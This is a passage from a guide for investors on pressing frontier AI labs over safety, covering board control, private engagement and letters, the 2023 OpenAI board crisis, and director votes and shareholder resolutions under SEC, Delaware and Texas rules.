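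The case for the trust is much stronger than the case for the founders' share. The trust already elects four of Anthropic's seven directors, so outside shareholders could not have taken over the board even if the founders had kept no special vote. Outside shareholders also could not have forced a sale by themselves, because Delaware law normally requires the board to approve a merger before shareholders vote on it. The Class F share gives the founders control of the other three seats, the power to defeat any resolution, and a veto over mergers and charter changes that a trust-elected board might propose. It seems to protect the founders from the trustees at least as much as it protects the mission from investors.

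An investor worried about safety should ask who could overrule the managers if they became reckless. At OpenAI, the Foundation could, but its directors would have to be willing to act against the company, and most of them also sit on the company's board. At Anthropic, the trust could replace most of the board unless founders and employees overrode it. At SpaceX and Meta, the controlling holder is also the chief executive, and no one else has enough votes to overrule him.

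| Lab | Listed in December 2026? | Who can win a board vote | What an ordinary holder can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | The trust for four seats; the founders for three | With Class A, vote on three seats, and win only if the founders deadlock; with Class N, no general vote |
| OpenAI | No; filed confidentially | The OpenAI Foundation, for every seat | Use any contractual rights and approach the company, the Foundation or the attorneys general; no vote on directors |
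| xAI, through SpaceX | Yes | Musk | Vote at SpaceX, but not win against Musk |
| Google DeepMind, through Alphabet | Yes | Page and Brin, if they agree | With Class A, vote, and possibly win if they disagree; with Class C, no vote |
| Meta | Yes | Zuckerberg | Vote, but not win against Zuckerberg |

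## Private dialogue and letters

Any investor can privately ask a lab for something, whatever rights its shares carry. But the lab can refuse without giving a reason, and if the investor can't win a vote, refusing may have no consequences for the lab. The investor's best protection is to make a request specific enough to tell whether the lab has met it.

### Turning a concern into a request

An investor usually begins with a broad worry, for example that a lab is releasing models before it understands them. It then has to choose something the lab could do about this by a certain date. "Take safety more seriously" is no use as an objective, because the lab can agree to it and change nothing. These three requests are easier to check:

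| Request | What to specify | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a risk report on schedule | The date, the dangers it must cover, and whether it includes models the lab uses only internally | Read the report on the due date |
| Admit an outside evaluator before a release | Who picks the evaluator, how many weeks of access it gets, and whether it can publish its findings | Ask the evaluator whether the lab kept to the terms |
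| Explain a weakened safety commitment | The old and new wording, the reason for the change, who approved it and what replaces it | Compare the answer with the earlier policy |

If the lab has already promised regular risk reports, investors who make the first request are only asking it to keep its word, and a refusal would be awkward to defend. The second request is harder to meet, because the lab has to show an unreleased model to outsiders and may have to delay the release if they find a problem. The third is the easiest to meet. An explanation doesn't restore the commitment, but it can show whether the directors discussed the change beforehand or learned of it afterwards.

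The investor also needs evidence. Without the lab's internal test results, it can use the published safety policy, the documents released with each model, evaluators' reports and court records. It should explain how the problem could cost investors money through lawsuits, lost customers or damage to other companies in their portfolios.

Investor-relations staff can forward a request but can't grant it. The investor should ask to meet the executive responsible for the policy and find out which directors oversee that executive. At OpenAI, the obvious person to approach is Zico Kolter. In May 2026 he still chaired the Foundation's safety committee and did not sit on the company's board, according to Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud*. Anthropic's investors can approach the board first and then Neil "Buddy" Shah, the chair of the Long-Term Benefit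 Trust. At SpaceX, the board is the highest body an investor can approach.

Investors should set deadlines around the lab's release schedule, because a lab can release several models during the 27 months of ShareAction's illustrative timetable. A request for outside evaluation should be due before the next major release, and a request to explain a policy change can be due within a month. After each meeting, the investor should send the lab a short note of what it agreed to do and by when, so that both sides have a record if they later disagree.

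### Writing the letter

If the deadline passes without a result, the investor can write to the chair of the board, with a copy to the body that appoints the directors. EOS regarded a call as a stronger step than a letter when it pressed Amazon. If the lab has already taken a call, a letter is still useful because it reaches people above the executive who refused and leaves a record.

One page is enough. The investor gives the size of its holding, the dates of earlier meetings and the answers it received. It then repeats the request in its original words, since new wording would let the lab answer a different question. A fund might write:

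> On 3 March we asked you to give an independent evaluator at least three weeks to test your next model before release. You released the model on 20 May without such a test. Please tell us by 30 June whether the board will require one for the next release and, if not, why.

The investor has to decide whether to say what it will do if the lab refuses. It should name only a step it can take and has approval to take. A private investor in OpenAI does not elect the directors, so it would look foolish threatening to vote against them. It could credibly say it will take evidence of a broken undertaking to the Delaware attorney general, or not join the next funding round. The investor should also state that it may publish the letter, so that the lab cannot later claim to have received it in confidence.

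### What PRI advises in private equity

PRI has written separate advice for private markets. *Stewardship in Private Equity* (PRI, 2024), a guide for general partners, draws on interviews with firms such as Blackstone, KKR and EQT, and on what PRI's private equity signatories reported in 2021 and 2023.

The guide describes the need for escalation as uncommon in private equity, especially for majority owners. In a buyout, the general partner acquires most of a company, appoints directors, often brings in a new chief executive, and typically keeps the company for three to seven years. Managers have little reason to ignore such an owner. PRI gives no count of how often its signatories escalate, and the people it interviewed were describing their own firms, so "uncommon" is an impression. That impression is plausible where the investor owns most of the company, but most investors in AI labs own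 a small fraction.

When a company stalls, PRI advises the general partner to find out whether it is unable or unwilling to act. A company that is unable may need training, more staff or a task broken into smaller steps. An unwilling one may respond to a better financial argument, or to evidence that its competitors already do what the investor wants. The same distinction is useful at a lab. If a lab has missed the date for a risk report because the team writing it is too small, a later date and a shorter first report may solve the problem, but if the lab does not want to publish, more time only helps it delay.

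The request can also move up through the company. According to PRI, managers come under pressure from the general partner's ESG specialists, the deal team that made the investment, and the company's own board. If managers dismiss the specialists, the directors can put the matter on the board's agenda, where managers have to answer for it. The board can also demand regular progress reports. In an extreme case, a majority owner can replace managers who obstruct the request.

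A minority investor can't do that, and what else it can do depends largely on whether it has a board seat. PRI describes three minority positions: co-investor with a board seat, co-investor without one, and growth investor. Co-investors invest beside a lead investor that owns the majority. Growth investors buy a minority stake in a company whose founders keep the majority, and they usually get a board seat. PRI thinks growth investors can use nearly all of a majority owner's methods, though with less power over governance and pay.

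A pension fund with shares in OpenAI fits none of these positions well. Like a growth investor, it has no majority investor to appeal to, but it also has no director to put its request on the agenda. It can write to the board and hope that someone there takes up the request.

Minority investors can best gain influence before they invest. PRI suggests they negotiate for a board seat, vetoes over certain decisions, or a clause on how they will work with the company on ESG matters. Those who prefer to leave such work to the lead investor still usually want notice of any serious controversy. Some of PRI's interviewees doubted the value of clauses that merely declare ESG important, so an investor in a lab should ask for something specific, such as a copy of every outside evaluation within 30 days. Ardian, a French investment firm, has set up committees at some companies where it holds a minority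 stake. They meet every quarter to discuss ESG with the company and the majority shareholder. A lab could give its investors a similar committee on safety, but a lab that is offered more money than it needs has little reason to agree.

#### Going past the lead investor

PRI warns co-investors against taking a request straight to the company. Doing so may confuse managers about what their investors want, and the company may waste time and money reconciling conflicting demands. The lead investor may also resent being bypassed and leave the co-investor out of future deals. Even co-investors with a board seat therefore often try to agree on a position with the lead investor first.

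The first two dangers are smaller at a lab than in a buyout, where the lead investor controls the company and can grant the request itself. The lead investor in a lab's funding round negotiates the price and terms for the others, but it generally has no power to make the lab do anything. It can pass on a co-investor's request, which may help if it has better access to the lab.

The smaller investor still risks being excluded from later deals, because the lead investor may influence who gets into the next round. A sensible compromise is to show the lead investor the request first, invite it to join, and agree on a date after which the smaller investor will write to the board alone.

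### What investors in unlisted labs report

Two large institutions that invested in Anthropic while it was private have published accounts of how they deal with private companies. Both accounts are general, and neither describes a request to a lab.

Baillie Gifford, an Edinburgh asset manager, had £217 billion under management and advice at the end of 2024. Three of its investment trusts have held Anthropic since autumn 2025, according to City AM's *Baillie Gifford in line for Anthropic windfall*. The firm's *Investment Stewardship Activities Report* (2025), which covers the year before that purchase, groups its work with private companies under capitalisation, governance and network. Baillie Gifford helps these companies raise money, prepare for a listing and recruit independent directors, and introduces them to useful people. In autumn 2023 it hosted about 30 finance chiefs in Scotland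 for a three-day forum on becoming a public company.

A company would welcome most of this help. It may still improve governance, since a founder who trusts an investor may take its advice on board appointments. But a client can learn little from it about what the firm would do if a founder refused a request.

Baillie Gifford presses the managers of its listed investments. After the German hydrogen developer HH2E collapsed, Baillie Gifford questioned the manager of Foresight Environmental Infrastructure, an investment company that had backed HH2E, about its valuations and planning. Baillie Gifford's multi-asset team then cut its holding in Foresight. Shares in an unlisted AI lab would have been harder to sell.

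Clients can check two later documents for evidence that the firm has pressed Anthropic. The firm's *Investment Stewardship Activities Report* on 2025 includes updates on escalated engagements, and the *Annual Report and Financial Statements* (2026) of Scottish Mortgage, the largest of the three trusts, has a section on stewardship and governance. A useful entry would give the request, the date and the lab's answer.

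Ontario Teachers', the Canadian pension plan, listed its part in Anthropic's Series F funding round among its main transactions of 2025. It says in its *2025 Annual Report* that its approach to working with a private company depends on how material the issue is, how much it has invested and how much influence it has over decisions, for instance through a board seat. Under that approach, a small stake in a lab would probably get little attention if the plan had no board seat, even if the risk were serious. The plan does not mention Anthropic in its account of stewardship at private companies.

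The Ontario Teachers' pension plan has shown that an investor can report on private companies in detail. By the end of 2025, its climate programme had engaged 32 of them, and 16 had set targets in line with the Paris climate agreement. The companies in the programme accounted for about 52% of the emissions it was meant to cover, against a goal of 67%, and the plan published the shortfall. It could report on AI labs in the same way, stating how many it holds, what it asked of each and how many agreed.

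### How often private requests succeed

The best figures on private engagement come from listed companies. In *Active ownership*, Dimson, Karakaş and Li (2015) studied the records of one large asset manager that pressed American companies on environmental, social and governance questions between 1999 and 2009. The manager contacted companies by letter, email and telephone and met their senior executives. It recorded whether each message only raised awareness of an issue or requested a specific change, and it logged a "milestone" when a company improved.

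Karakaş (2015), in a summary also titled *Active Ownership*, gave these results for 2,152 sequences of engagement at 613 companies:

| | All | Environmental and social | Governance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequences | 2,152 | 1,252 | 900 |
| Success rate | 18% | 13% | 24% |

A successful sequence of engagements had two or three on average. The median time from first contact to success was one year, and the mean was nearly a year and a half.

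The researchers also compared the share prices of the companies the manager had engaged with those of companies of similar size. Over the year after first contact, the engaged companies did 2.3 percentage points better. Those that made the requested change did 7.1 points better, and the researchers found no market reaction where the engagement failed. An investor can use this to argue that a request need not hurt shareholders.

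The size of the gain is less certain. In an earlier draft, Dimson, Karakaş and Li (2012) put it at 4.4 points for successful engagements, so the estimate seems to depend heavily on how one measures the gain. Some of the companies that agreed may also have been improving already, and so had money and attention to spare for the manager's request.

A safety request to a lab is more like the environmental and social requests than the governance requests, so a success rate of about one in eight is the more relevant starting point. Even that may be too high. The asset manager could vote its shares at every company in the sample and exclude companies from its funds, and the companies that received its letters knew this. Outside investors in OpenAI or Anthropic have no comparable voting power to back their letters.

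Public pressure also contributed to some of the successes. In one example, a technology company adopted a recycling plan after three engagements, but the first came after a public demand by Greenpeace. The manager's private requests may have worked partly because the company already faced public pressure.

The companies also differed from AI labs. They tended to be large, mature businesses that were performing poorly, and their executives may have welcomed a big shareholder's support. A lab whose sales are growing severalfold each year doesn't need that support. A median of one year is also slow for a lab that may have replaced its main model by then.

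However, some of the findings favour investors in labs. Companies were more likely to agree to a request if they cared about their reputation and had the capacity to make the change. Frontier labs care about their reputation because they sell to cautious corporate customers and compete for a small pool of researchers, and they have the money and skill to do what the investor asks. Requests also succeeded more often when the manager worked with other investors or interested groups, especially on environmental and social questions, so a lone investor with a small stake has good reason to look for allies early.

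### OpenAI in November 2023

Sam Altman's dismissal and return at OpenAI show that investors without board votes can help force a change at a frontier lab. On 17 November 2023, the nonprofit's board voted 4–0 to dismiss him. The directors relied partly on a report by Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist and one of the four. The report accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of creating an environment unsuited to developing advanced AI safely, according to Piedmont Exedra's *Musk v Altman day 9 Microsoft OpenAI witnesses defend evolving partnership* (2026).

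#### Who pressed the board

Microsoft had committed $13 billion to OpenAI. Its contracts allowed it to place 20 of its employees there and to take part in "major decisions" that affected how OpenAI commercialised its technology. But Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, later testified that he had no prior knowledge of Sam Altman's dismissal.

The venture capital firms had less leverage. Most had invested that April by buying shares from existing holders in a $300 million tender offer. Mathews (2023), in *OpenAI’s venture capital investors keeping legal action on the table*, reported that this gave them a share of profits but "limited leverage at the company and no actual control". Fortune (2023) reported that OpenAI had also asked everyone who invested in its commercial arm to sign a statement that its founding charter "always comes first". Investors who sued the board for putting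 the mission ahead of their returns would have had to explain why they had agreed to that priority.

Mollman (2023), in *OpenAI investors are pushing for Sam Altman's return*, reported that by Sunday, Microsoft, Thrive Capital, Tiger Global and other investors were working to bring Altman back and replace the board, and had begun to consider new directors. Fortune (2023) also relayed a Forbes report, based on anonymous sources, of a plan to threaten the board with lawsuits and the loss of computing power. The venture firms were still considering a lawsuit on Monday, and Altman returned before any of them filed one.

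#### What gave Microsoft its leverage

OpenAI ran its models on Microsoft's computers. Microsoft had not yet paid much of the $13 billion it had promised, and Mollman questioned whether OpenAI could stay in business without Microsoft's support. Microsoft also had a licence to OpenAI's technology, so it could have continued the work if OpenAI had collapsed.

Late on Sunday, Nadella announced that Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, would lead a new AI laboratory at Microsoft, which was also willing to hire the rest of OpenAI's staff. By the end of Monday, 747 of OpenAI's 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned and reinstated Altman, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023).

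Microsoft's offer put pressure on the other investors. If the staff moved, Microsoft would gain a laboratory, while the venture firms would own part of a company without employees. Employees also had money at stake. A second tender offer, already under way, would have let them sell shares at a valuation of $86 billion, about three times the April price. Mathews reported that the tender offer would probably collapse without Altman.

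#### How much the staff's threat mattered

The employees' threat to resign seems to have decided the outcome, and Microsoft's offer to hire them all made it believable. Helen Toner, one of the directors who had voted to dismiss Altman, testified about this in May 2026 in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Microsoft. She said Microsoft's involvement "significantly increased the credibility of employees' threats", as quoted by Luciano-Adams (2026) in *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI*. A board may doubt that hundreds of people will all give up their salaries, but it has less reason to when another employer has offered them jobs.

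Sutskever, who reversed his vote, testified that he feared the instability would destroy OpenAI, and called the decision "a Hail Mary". Nadella said Microsoft made the job offers because of the danger of a mass departure. All three witnesses had reputations to protect, and Microsoft was a defendant. But Toner and Nadella, who were on opposite sides in 2023, both took the staff's threat seriously.

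Microsoft's influence continued after Altman's return. Three of the four directors who had voted to dismiss him resigned. Microsoft had no right to choose directors, but the people who had that right consulted it about replacements. Nadella acknowledged vetoing some candidates and approving others. He testified that he had suggested "mostly general business leaders" because safety had not seemed to be the problem. Bret Taylor, who now chairs the board, pointed out that the outgoing directors had formally made the appointments.

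#### Why a safety request would be harder

Investors used this influence to restore Sam Altman, the OpenAI chief executive whom the board had dismissed partly over concerns about safety. They succeeded because Microsoft, the main investor, wanted the same thing as the executives and nearly all the staff, and most of them would have lost money if Altman had not returned. A request to delay a model until outsiders have tested it would divide that group, because Microsoft earns money when OpenAI's models reach customers and employees who own shares gain from growth.

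A pension fund also can't offer jobs to 770 people or switch off a lab's computers. It could gain similar leverage only by persuading a supplier or the lab's staff to support its request. Staff might support it, since some people join labs out of worry about the technology, but an outside investor can do little to organise them.

### How private engagement fails

When private dialogue fails, the lab usually stays polite and keeps meeting with the investor rather than refusing outright. The investor may not notice for a year or two that nothing has changed.

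One sign that an investor has stopped pressing a concern is that it can list its meetings but not what came of them. In a 2024 meeting with American Tower, which owns communications sites, Baillie Gifford learned that climate-related events affect 30 to 40 of the company's sites in an average year. It found the discussion useful but recorded no request for change. That is reasonable research, and Baillie Gifford did not claim that it was escalation. But an investor that has three such meetings with a lab about the same concern is no longer pressing it. PRI similarly counts collecting data from a company as stewardship only if the investor expects the figures to improve or encourages the company to publish them.

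A lab can also keep an investor busy by offering meetings with increasingly senior people. The investor may meet the policy manager, then the head of safety, and then the chief executive, without any progress on the request. Senior people are worth meeting because they have the authority to agree to it. If the chief executive has not agreed by the deadline, the investor should send the letter.

#### Confidentiality that blocks later steps

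A lab may offer to show an investor its test results if the investor signs a confidentiality agreement. If the results confirm the investor's fears, the agreement may prevent it from quoting them in a public letter or explaining to other investors why they should join its campaign.

Private information from a listed lab may also stop an investor from selling. US rules generally bar a listed company from giving important unpublished information to selected investors unless they agree to keep it confidential, and an investor that has it must not trade on it. A pension fund that accepts a private briefing from Anthropic could therefore be unable to sell its shares until the company publishes the information.

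The investor can reduce this risk by first asking for an answer the lab is willing to publish. If it needs confidential material, it should limit the confidentiality agreement to named documents, set an end date, and keep the right to repeat anything it already knew. It should also keep the right to say publicly that it made a request and that the lab refused. A lab that will discuss safety only under a broad agreement with no end date may be trying to keep the investor quiet.

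#### Fear of missing the next round

Investors in private labs also worry about losing their place. Baillie Gifford wrote in its *Portfolio update Q4 2025* (2025) that "private companies choose their investors" and credited its supportive approach with helping it invest in the best ones. That gives investors a good reason to be pleasant, but also a reason to drop requests that annoy the founders. The rewards for staying welcome can be very large. City AM reported that two of Baillie Gifford's trusts could book a gain of more than five times their initial investment in Anthropic.

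This fear is hard to see from outside because the investor never has to admit it. Its own staff may notice that a deadline has moved to just after a funding round closes, or that the people who want a larger allocation have softened the letter. An investor can guard against this by having someone outside the deal team approve any change to the request or its deadline, and by recording the reason.

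A listing removes much of the problem, since anyone can buy Anthropic's Class A shares on Nasdaq without the company's approval. At OpenAI, an investor that wants more shares may still need the company's goodwill. But a lab needs its investors most during a funding round, so an investor that waits until the round has closed to raise its concerns misses its best opportunity to be heard.

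## Votes against directors, shareholder resolutions and lawsuits

An investor whose letter a lab has ignored may still have a vote at the annual meeting, the right to propose a shareholder resolution, or grounds to sue. At a founder-controlled lab, votes and resolutions that the founders oppose will fail. The investor therefore needs to know what a losing vote can achieve and how to interpret the count to show others how much support there was.

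### How a director vote works

Some weeks before its annual meeting, a listed company sends shareholders a proxy statement that names its nominees for the board. Most shareholders don't attend the meeting and instead use a proxy card, usually online, to instruct someone there how to cast their votes. There are normally exactly as many nominees as seats.

Under plurality voting, the default in Delaware and Texas, the nominees with the most votes win, so an unopposed nominee needs only one vote. Under this system, shareholders can only support a nominee or withhold their votes, which investors treat as voting against. Many large companies have switched to majority voting, under which a sitting director who gets more votes against than for must offer to resign, though the board can decline. Where one holder has most of the votes, the system hardly matters, because that holder can give every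 nominee a majority.

An investor can also nominate its own candidates. Since 2022, federal rules have put both sides' nominees on the same proxy card, but the challenger must solicit the holders of at least 67% of the voting power, which is expensive for a contest it can't win.

Holders of ordinary voting shares can vote on directors at SpaceX, Meta and Alphabet. At Anthropic they can vote on three of the seven seats, and at OpenAI on none. Dario and Daniela Amodei and Yasmin Razavi held those three Anthropic seats in October, before the listing. Daniela Amodei is the obvious target for a complaint about oversight because she chairs the board, according to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026).

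The trust fills the other four seats. In October, loops recorded that it had chosen Reed Hastings, Chris Liddell and Vas Narasimhan and had one seat still to fill. An investor that blames these directors for a weak safety policy can only write to the trustees.

A vote against a director can harm the director's career even when it fails. Aggarwal, Dahiya and Prabhala (2019), in *The power of shareholder votes*, studied uncontested elections at American companies, where nearly every director wins. Directors who met heavy opposition were more likely to leave the board afterwards. Those who stayed tended to move to less prominent positions and had fewer opportunities on other boards. Most American companies have no controlling shareholder, so the effect is probably weaker at a lab that has one. A controlling founder does not need pension funds' support to stay in the job, but an outside director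 who also sits on the board of an ordinary company may need those funds' votes there.

### Reading the result

A US listed company must publish the count within four business days of the meeting. The headline percentage is misleading at a controlled company because the controlling holder's votes swamp everyone else's. To find out what the other shareholders thought, an investor can use this formula:

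opposition among independent holders = votes against, as a share of all votes ÷ independent holders' share of all votes

When a founder controls most of the votes, a director can win even if most independent votes go against them. For example, if a founder has 85% of the votes and a director wins with 9% against, independent holders have the other 15%, so 9 ÷ 15 = 60% of their votes went against the director. This calculation assumes that the founder cast every vote for the director.

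Fixed thresholds for dissent make little sense at a company where one shareholder holds 85% of the votes. Britain's corporate governance code, for instance, expects a board to explain itself when at least 20% of votes go against its recommendation. Even if every other shareholder voted against the board, opposition would reach only 15%.

Anthropic's founders own Class A shares as well as the Class F share, so the independent share is smaller than the 49.9% that belongs to Class A as a whole.

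Vonk (2026), in *Anthropic goes public*, reports that Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund holds 6.5% of all the company's stock. Lichtenberg puts the fund's holding at 846.8 million shares, which implies a total of about 13.0 billion. The press valuation implies 18 billion shares, but that figure probably includes options and other stock that employees do not yet own and cannot vote.

1. The fund, Amazon and Google hold 34.5% of the stock in non-voting Class N shares. The other companies that bought stock alongside the listing add about 1.5%, which makes 36%.
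2. The remaining 64%, or about 8.3 billion shares, is Class A.
3. Seven founders with about 240 million Class A shares each own nearly 1.7 billion, or 20% of the class.
4. Independent holders have the other 80% of Class A. Their share of the general vote is 0.80 × 49.9%, or about 40%.

On this count the founders have about 60% of the general vote, compared with 57% based on the larger share count. If 24% of all votes went against Daniela Amodei, opposition among independent holders would be 24 ÷ 40 = 60%. An investor that forgot to subtract the founders' Class A shares would calculate 24 ÷ 49.9 = 48% and wrongly report that most independent holders had supported her.

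The 40% is an estimate. Unreported Class N holdings could move it by a percentage point or so, and the company's first proxy statement should give better figures. The estimate also counts employees as independent, although many of them may side with the founders.

Turnout matters more, because the formula works only if both percentages are shares of the votes actually cast, and founders always vote while many small shareholders don't. If independent holders cast only 32 of their 40 points, and 24 of those go against the director, the company would report 24 ÷ 92, or 26%, against. Dividing that by 40% gives 65%, but the true figure is 24 ÷ 32 = 75%. It is safer to use the published vote counts, subtracting the founders' votes from the total cast and dividing the votes against by what remains.

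### Who can file a resolution

A vote against a director shows that shareholders are unhappy but not what they want. They can use a resolution to make a specific request, such as asking the board to publish a risk report before each major release. In the United States, the Securities and Exchange Commission's (SEC) Rule 14a-8 has long required listed companies to include qualifying shareholder proposals in their own proxy statements, so filers don't have to pay to send documents to every shareholder.

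To qualify, a shareholder must have held voting stock continuously in one of these amounts:

- $2,000 for three years
- $15,000 for two years
- $25,000 for one year

Shareholders can't combine their holdings to reach the amounts required to file a proposal. Each may file one proposal per meeting and must offer times to discuss it with the company. The proposal and its supporting statement can total at most 500 words. Holders of non-voting stock don't qualify, so Amazon could not file at Anthropic, where its large stake is non-voting.

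The company can leave out a proposal on several grounds, of which the most important for a lab is "ordinary business", meaning routine decisions that belong to management. A proposal can survive that objection if it raises a significant policy issue, and SEC staff applied this exception in January 2024 when they refused to let Apple and Disney exclude resolutions on AI. But a company may also exclude a proposal that micromanages it, so an investor who rightly made a specific request in private may have trouble putting the same request in a resolution. "Give an evaluator three weeks with each model" is easy to check, but the company could object to it as micromanagement. The investor could instead file a resolution asking the company to "report on how the board oversees outside testing", which is harder to exclude but asks for less, and keep pressing for the three weeks in private.

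#### Advisory and binding resolutions

A board may ignore an advisory resolution that passes, though directors who do so risk opposition at the next election. Shareholders can also propose a binding change to the bylaws, the company's internal rules. Under Delaware law, such a bylaw can regulate how the board makes decisions but cannot dictate substantive business decisions. It might require the board to receive a safety report before each release, but probably could not forbid the release.

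For an investor in a founder-controlled lab, a binding resolution has little advantage over an advisory one, because the founders can defeat either just as easily. It may also win fewer votes, since some investors will support a request but not an order.

#### Trying again the next year

Campaigners often file the same resolution several years running and try to increase its support. The SEC's rule lets a company exclude a repeat if the last vote was within three years and fell below a minimum. Because the rule counts all the votes cast, including those of the controlling holder, the same minimum demands far more of independent shareholders at a controlled company. The formula gives the support they would have to provide, assuming everyone votes and the founders oppose the resolution:

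| Votes on the subject in the past five years | Minimum support last time | Independent support needed with an 85% holder | Independent support needed at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 5% | 33% | 12.5% |
| Two | 15% | 100% | 37.5% |
| Three or more | 25% | Impossible | 62.5% |

At a company with an 85% holder, a campaign will almost certainly end after its second vote. Independent investors at Anthropic could keep one going, but at every vote after the third they would need to win over more than three fifths of their group. An investor with few attempts should discuss a resolution with other large holders before filing it.

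### What the SEC changed in 2025 and 2026

The SEC has made it easier for companies to exclude shareholder resolutions and now proposes to abandon its rule on them. In February 2025 its staff went back to judging whether a policy issue is significant to the company, rather than to society. That change hurts filers who raise AI at companies that merely use it, but it should matter much less at a lab, where AI is the whole business.

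In November 2025 the SEC staff went further, announcing that it would stop ruling on most disputes over excluded proposals for the season running to September 2026. If a company stated that it had a reasonable basis for leaving out a proposal, the staff would not object. A shareholder who disagreed could sue in federal court, which costs far more than filing a proposal.

In September 2026 the SEC proposed to end the federal right to bring shareholder proposals. *Rescission of Rule 14a-8's Federal Regulation of Shareholder Proposals* (SEC, 2026) would leave the role of these proposals to state law and each company's governing documents. The SEC allowed 60 days for comments.

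A companion change would weaken the alternative of raising a resolution at the meeting without the company's help. Shareholders who return the company's proxy card authorize it to vote on their behalf, and the SEC would let the company use that authority more widely on proposals missing from its own materials. The company could then vote shareholders' stock against a resolution they had never seen. Shareholders could opt out, but many small holders would probably not bother.

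The states are not ready to regulate shareholder proposals themselves. For more than 80 years, Delaware did not expressly say whether shareholders have a right to put an advisory proposal in a company's proxy materials, because the federal rule largely settled the matter. *Delaware Gets into the Shareholder Proposal Game* (Hunter, 2026) reports that the Delaware Corporation Law Council, the group of practitioners who draft most of the state's corporate-law amendments, took up the subject on 9 November. The council's decision matters to Anthropic's shareholders because Anthropic is a Delaware company.

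Law360's *Investors Wary Of State Shareholder Proposal Retrenchment* reports that investor advocates fear a "race to the bottom", in which states compete for companies by offering boards more protection. The fear seems reasonable, because managers have a large say in where a company incorporates and small shareholders have almost none. Supporters of the change can reply that states have always governed most relations between shareholders and boards.

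### What Texas lets companies require

SpaceX is a Texas company, and Texas has already passed a law that limits who may file. A listed company based in the state can require anyone who proposes a resolution to meet three conditions:

- The shareholder owns voting shares worth $1 million, or 3% of the voting shares if that is less.
- It has held them for six months, and keeps them through the meeting.
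- It solicits the holders of at least 67% of the voting power.

The conditions do not apply to director nominations. At a company as large as SpaceX, $1 million is always the lower amount. Any sizeable pension fund can meet this threshold, but it is 40 times the $25,000 that the federal rule requires of a shareholder who has held shares for one year.

The third condition is the expensive one because it removes the main benefit of the federal rule. The filer has to solicit the other shareholders itself, with its own documents and at its own expense. The condition also has an absurd result at a founder-controlled company. Musk has more than half the votes at SpaceX, so a filer can't reach the required 67% by soliciting everyone else. It would have to solicit Musk's vote before it could propose a resolution that he could then defeat.

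These limits apply only if a company opts in, but Sautter and Baheti (2026) point out in *Delaware and Texas Are Moving Toward India on Shareholder Rights* that the board can do this on its own. A shareholder who qualifies in January may therefore no longer qualify in July with the same shares. An investor should read SpaceX's current bylaws before preparing a resolution and again before filing it. Sautter and Baheti see a general shift from rights that come with any amount of stock to rights that require a minimum holding.

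### Why private labs are different

Shareholders in a private lab have no public proxy process. The SEC's proxy rules apply to companies that have registered a class of shares with it, usually listed companies. While OpenAI remains private, it sends out no public proxy statement and has no duty to print shareholder resolutions or publish vote counts. An investor could write and circulate a resolution but might not know who the other shareholders are.

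Private companies often avoid meetings by using written consent. Delaware law lets shareholders approve an action by signing a document if the signers hold enough votes to have passed it at a meeting. Shareholders who did not sign must receive prompt notice, but it can come after the decision. Written consent therefore usually helps whoever already has the votes. A group of investors could also use it if together they held a majority of the class whose approval the lab needed.

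Class votes are more useful because only the holders of one kind of share take part, so a small group can win without being outvoted by other shareholders. Delaware law requires a class vote for some charter changes. Many investors also negotiate protective provisions, which list things the company may not do without their class's consent. These typically include selling the company, creating shares that rank ahead of theirs and changing the size of the board.

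None of these normally covers the release of a model. Such protections usually don't extend to safety, as Anthropic's private charter shows. For certain matters listed in an unpublished agreement, an earlier version required approval from either 61% of the directors or the director elected by preferred shareholders. According to loops, that director had only one special role left in the charter by October 2026. If the company issued certain kinds of new stock without the director's approval, provisions protecting existing investors from dilution took effect.

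Investors can still use a financial veto to obtain a non-financial concession. If a lab needs a class of investors to approve a new round or to give up their special rights before a listing, they can ask for a published risk report in return. OpenAI's planned listing may create such an opportunity, depending on the terms of its shares. The investors would have to agree among themselves and ask before they sign. Many won't want the report enough to delay a listing that would make them money.

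### Whether losing resolutions change anything

Shareholder resolutions at ordinary listed companies can work even when they do not win a majority. *Shareholder Activism on Sustainability Issues* (Grewal, Serafeim and Yoon, 2016) examined 2,665 proposals on environmental, social and governance matters that investors filed between 1999 and 2013. Almost none won a majority, but the companies improved afterwards on the issue the proposal had raised.

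Part of the explanation is bargaining before the vote. Once an investor files a proposal, the company has to fight it in public or negotiate, and many filers withdraw when they get part of what they asked for. A large minority vote can also persuade a board to act before the minority grows. The study doesn't show that proposals caused all the improvement, since investors may choose companies where change is already under way. Scores for environmental and social performance also tend to rise when a company adopts new policies or publishes reports, whether or not these change what it does.

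Disclosure is the easiest concession for shareholders to win. Flammer, Toffel and Viswanathan (2021), in *Shareholder activism and firms' voluntary disclosure of climate change risks*, found that large American companies disclosed more about their climate risks after shareholders pressed them on environmental issues. The effect was stronger when the pressure came from institutional investors, and stronger still when those investors were long-term holders. A request for a published AI risk report closely resembles the requests in that study and comes from the same kind of investor.

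The evidence from founder-controlled companies is less encouraging. Investors at Meta and Alphabet have repeatedly filed resolutions asking for one vote per share. The founders have defeated them every time, even though outside shareholders strongly supported them, and both companies have kept share classes with unequal votes. But these resolutions are the least likely to succeed because they ask the founders to give up control. A founder who would never do that might still publish a report to avoid another embarrassing vote.

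A resolution at a lab is therefore most worth filing when investors use it to request information that the founders have no strong reason to withhold. It also helps investors find allies, because they can see from the vote count how many others share their concern, which they cannot learn from a private letter. Resolutions on AI at Microsoft, Amazon and Alphabet are more direct tests.

### The first dates for Anthropic and SpaceX

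An investor who buys shares in a newly listed lab can vote long before they can file a shareholder resolution. US exchanges require a newly listed company to hold its first annual meeting within a year of the end of the financial year in which it listed. Anthropic and SpaceX both listed in 2026, so they must hold theirs by 31 December 2027. Either could do so much earlier, and many companies choose May or June.

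Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026, the date Anthropic (2026) had announced when it set the price. SpaceX had listed by 21 October 2026, when an opinion column, Chief Investment Officer's *Why the SEC Should Reverse Course on Shareholder Arbitration Clauses*, discussed its offering. People who bought at the listing would reach the federal holding periods on the dates below, which for SpaceX are the latest possible:

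| | Anthropic | SpaceX |
|---|---|---|
| First vote on directors | In 2027 | By the end of 2027 |
| Can file with $25,000 | 19 November 2027 | 21 October 2027 |
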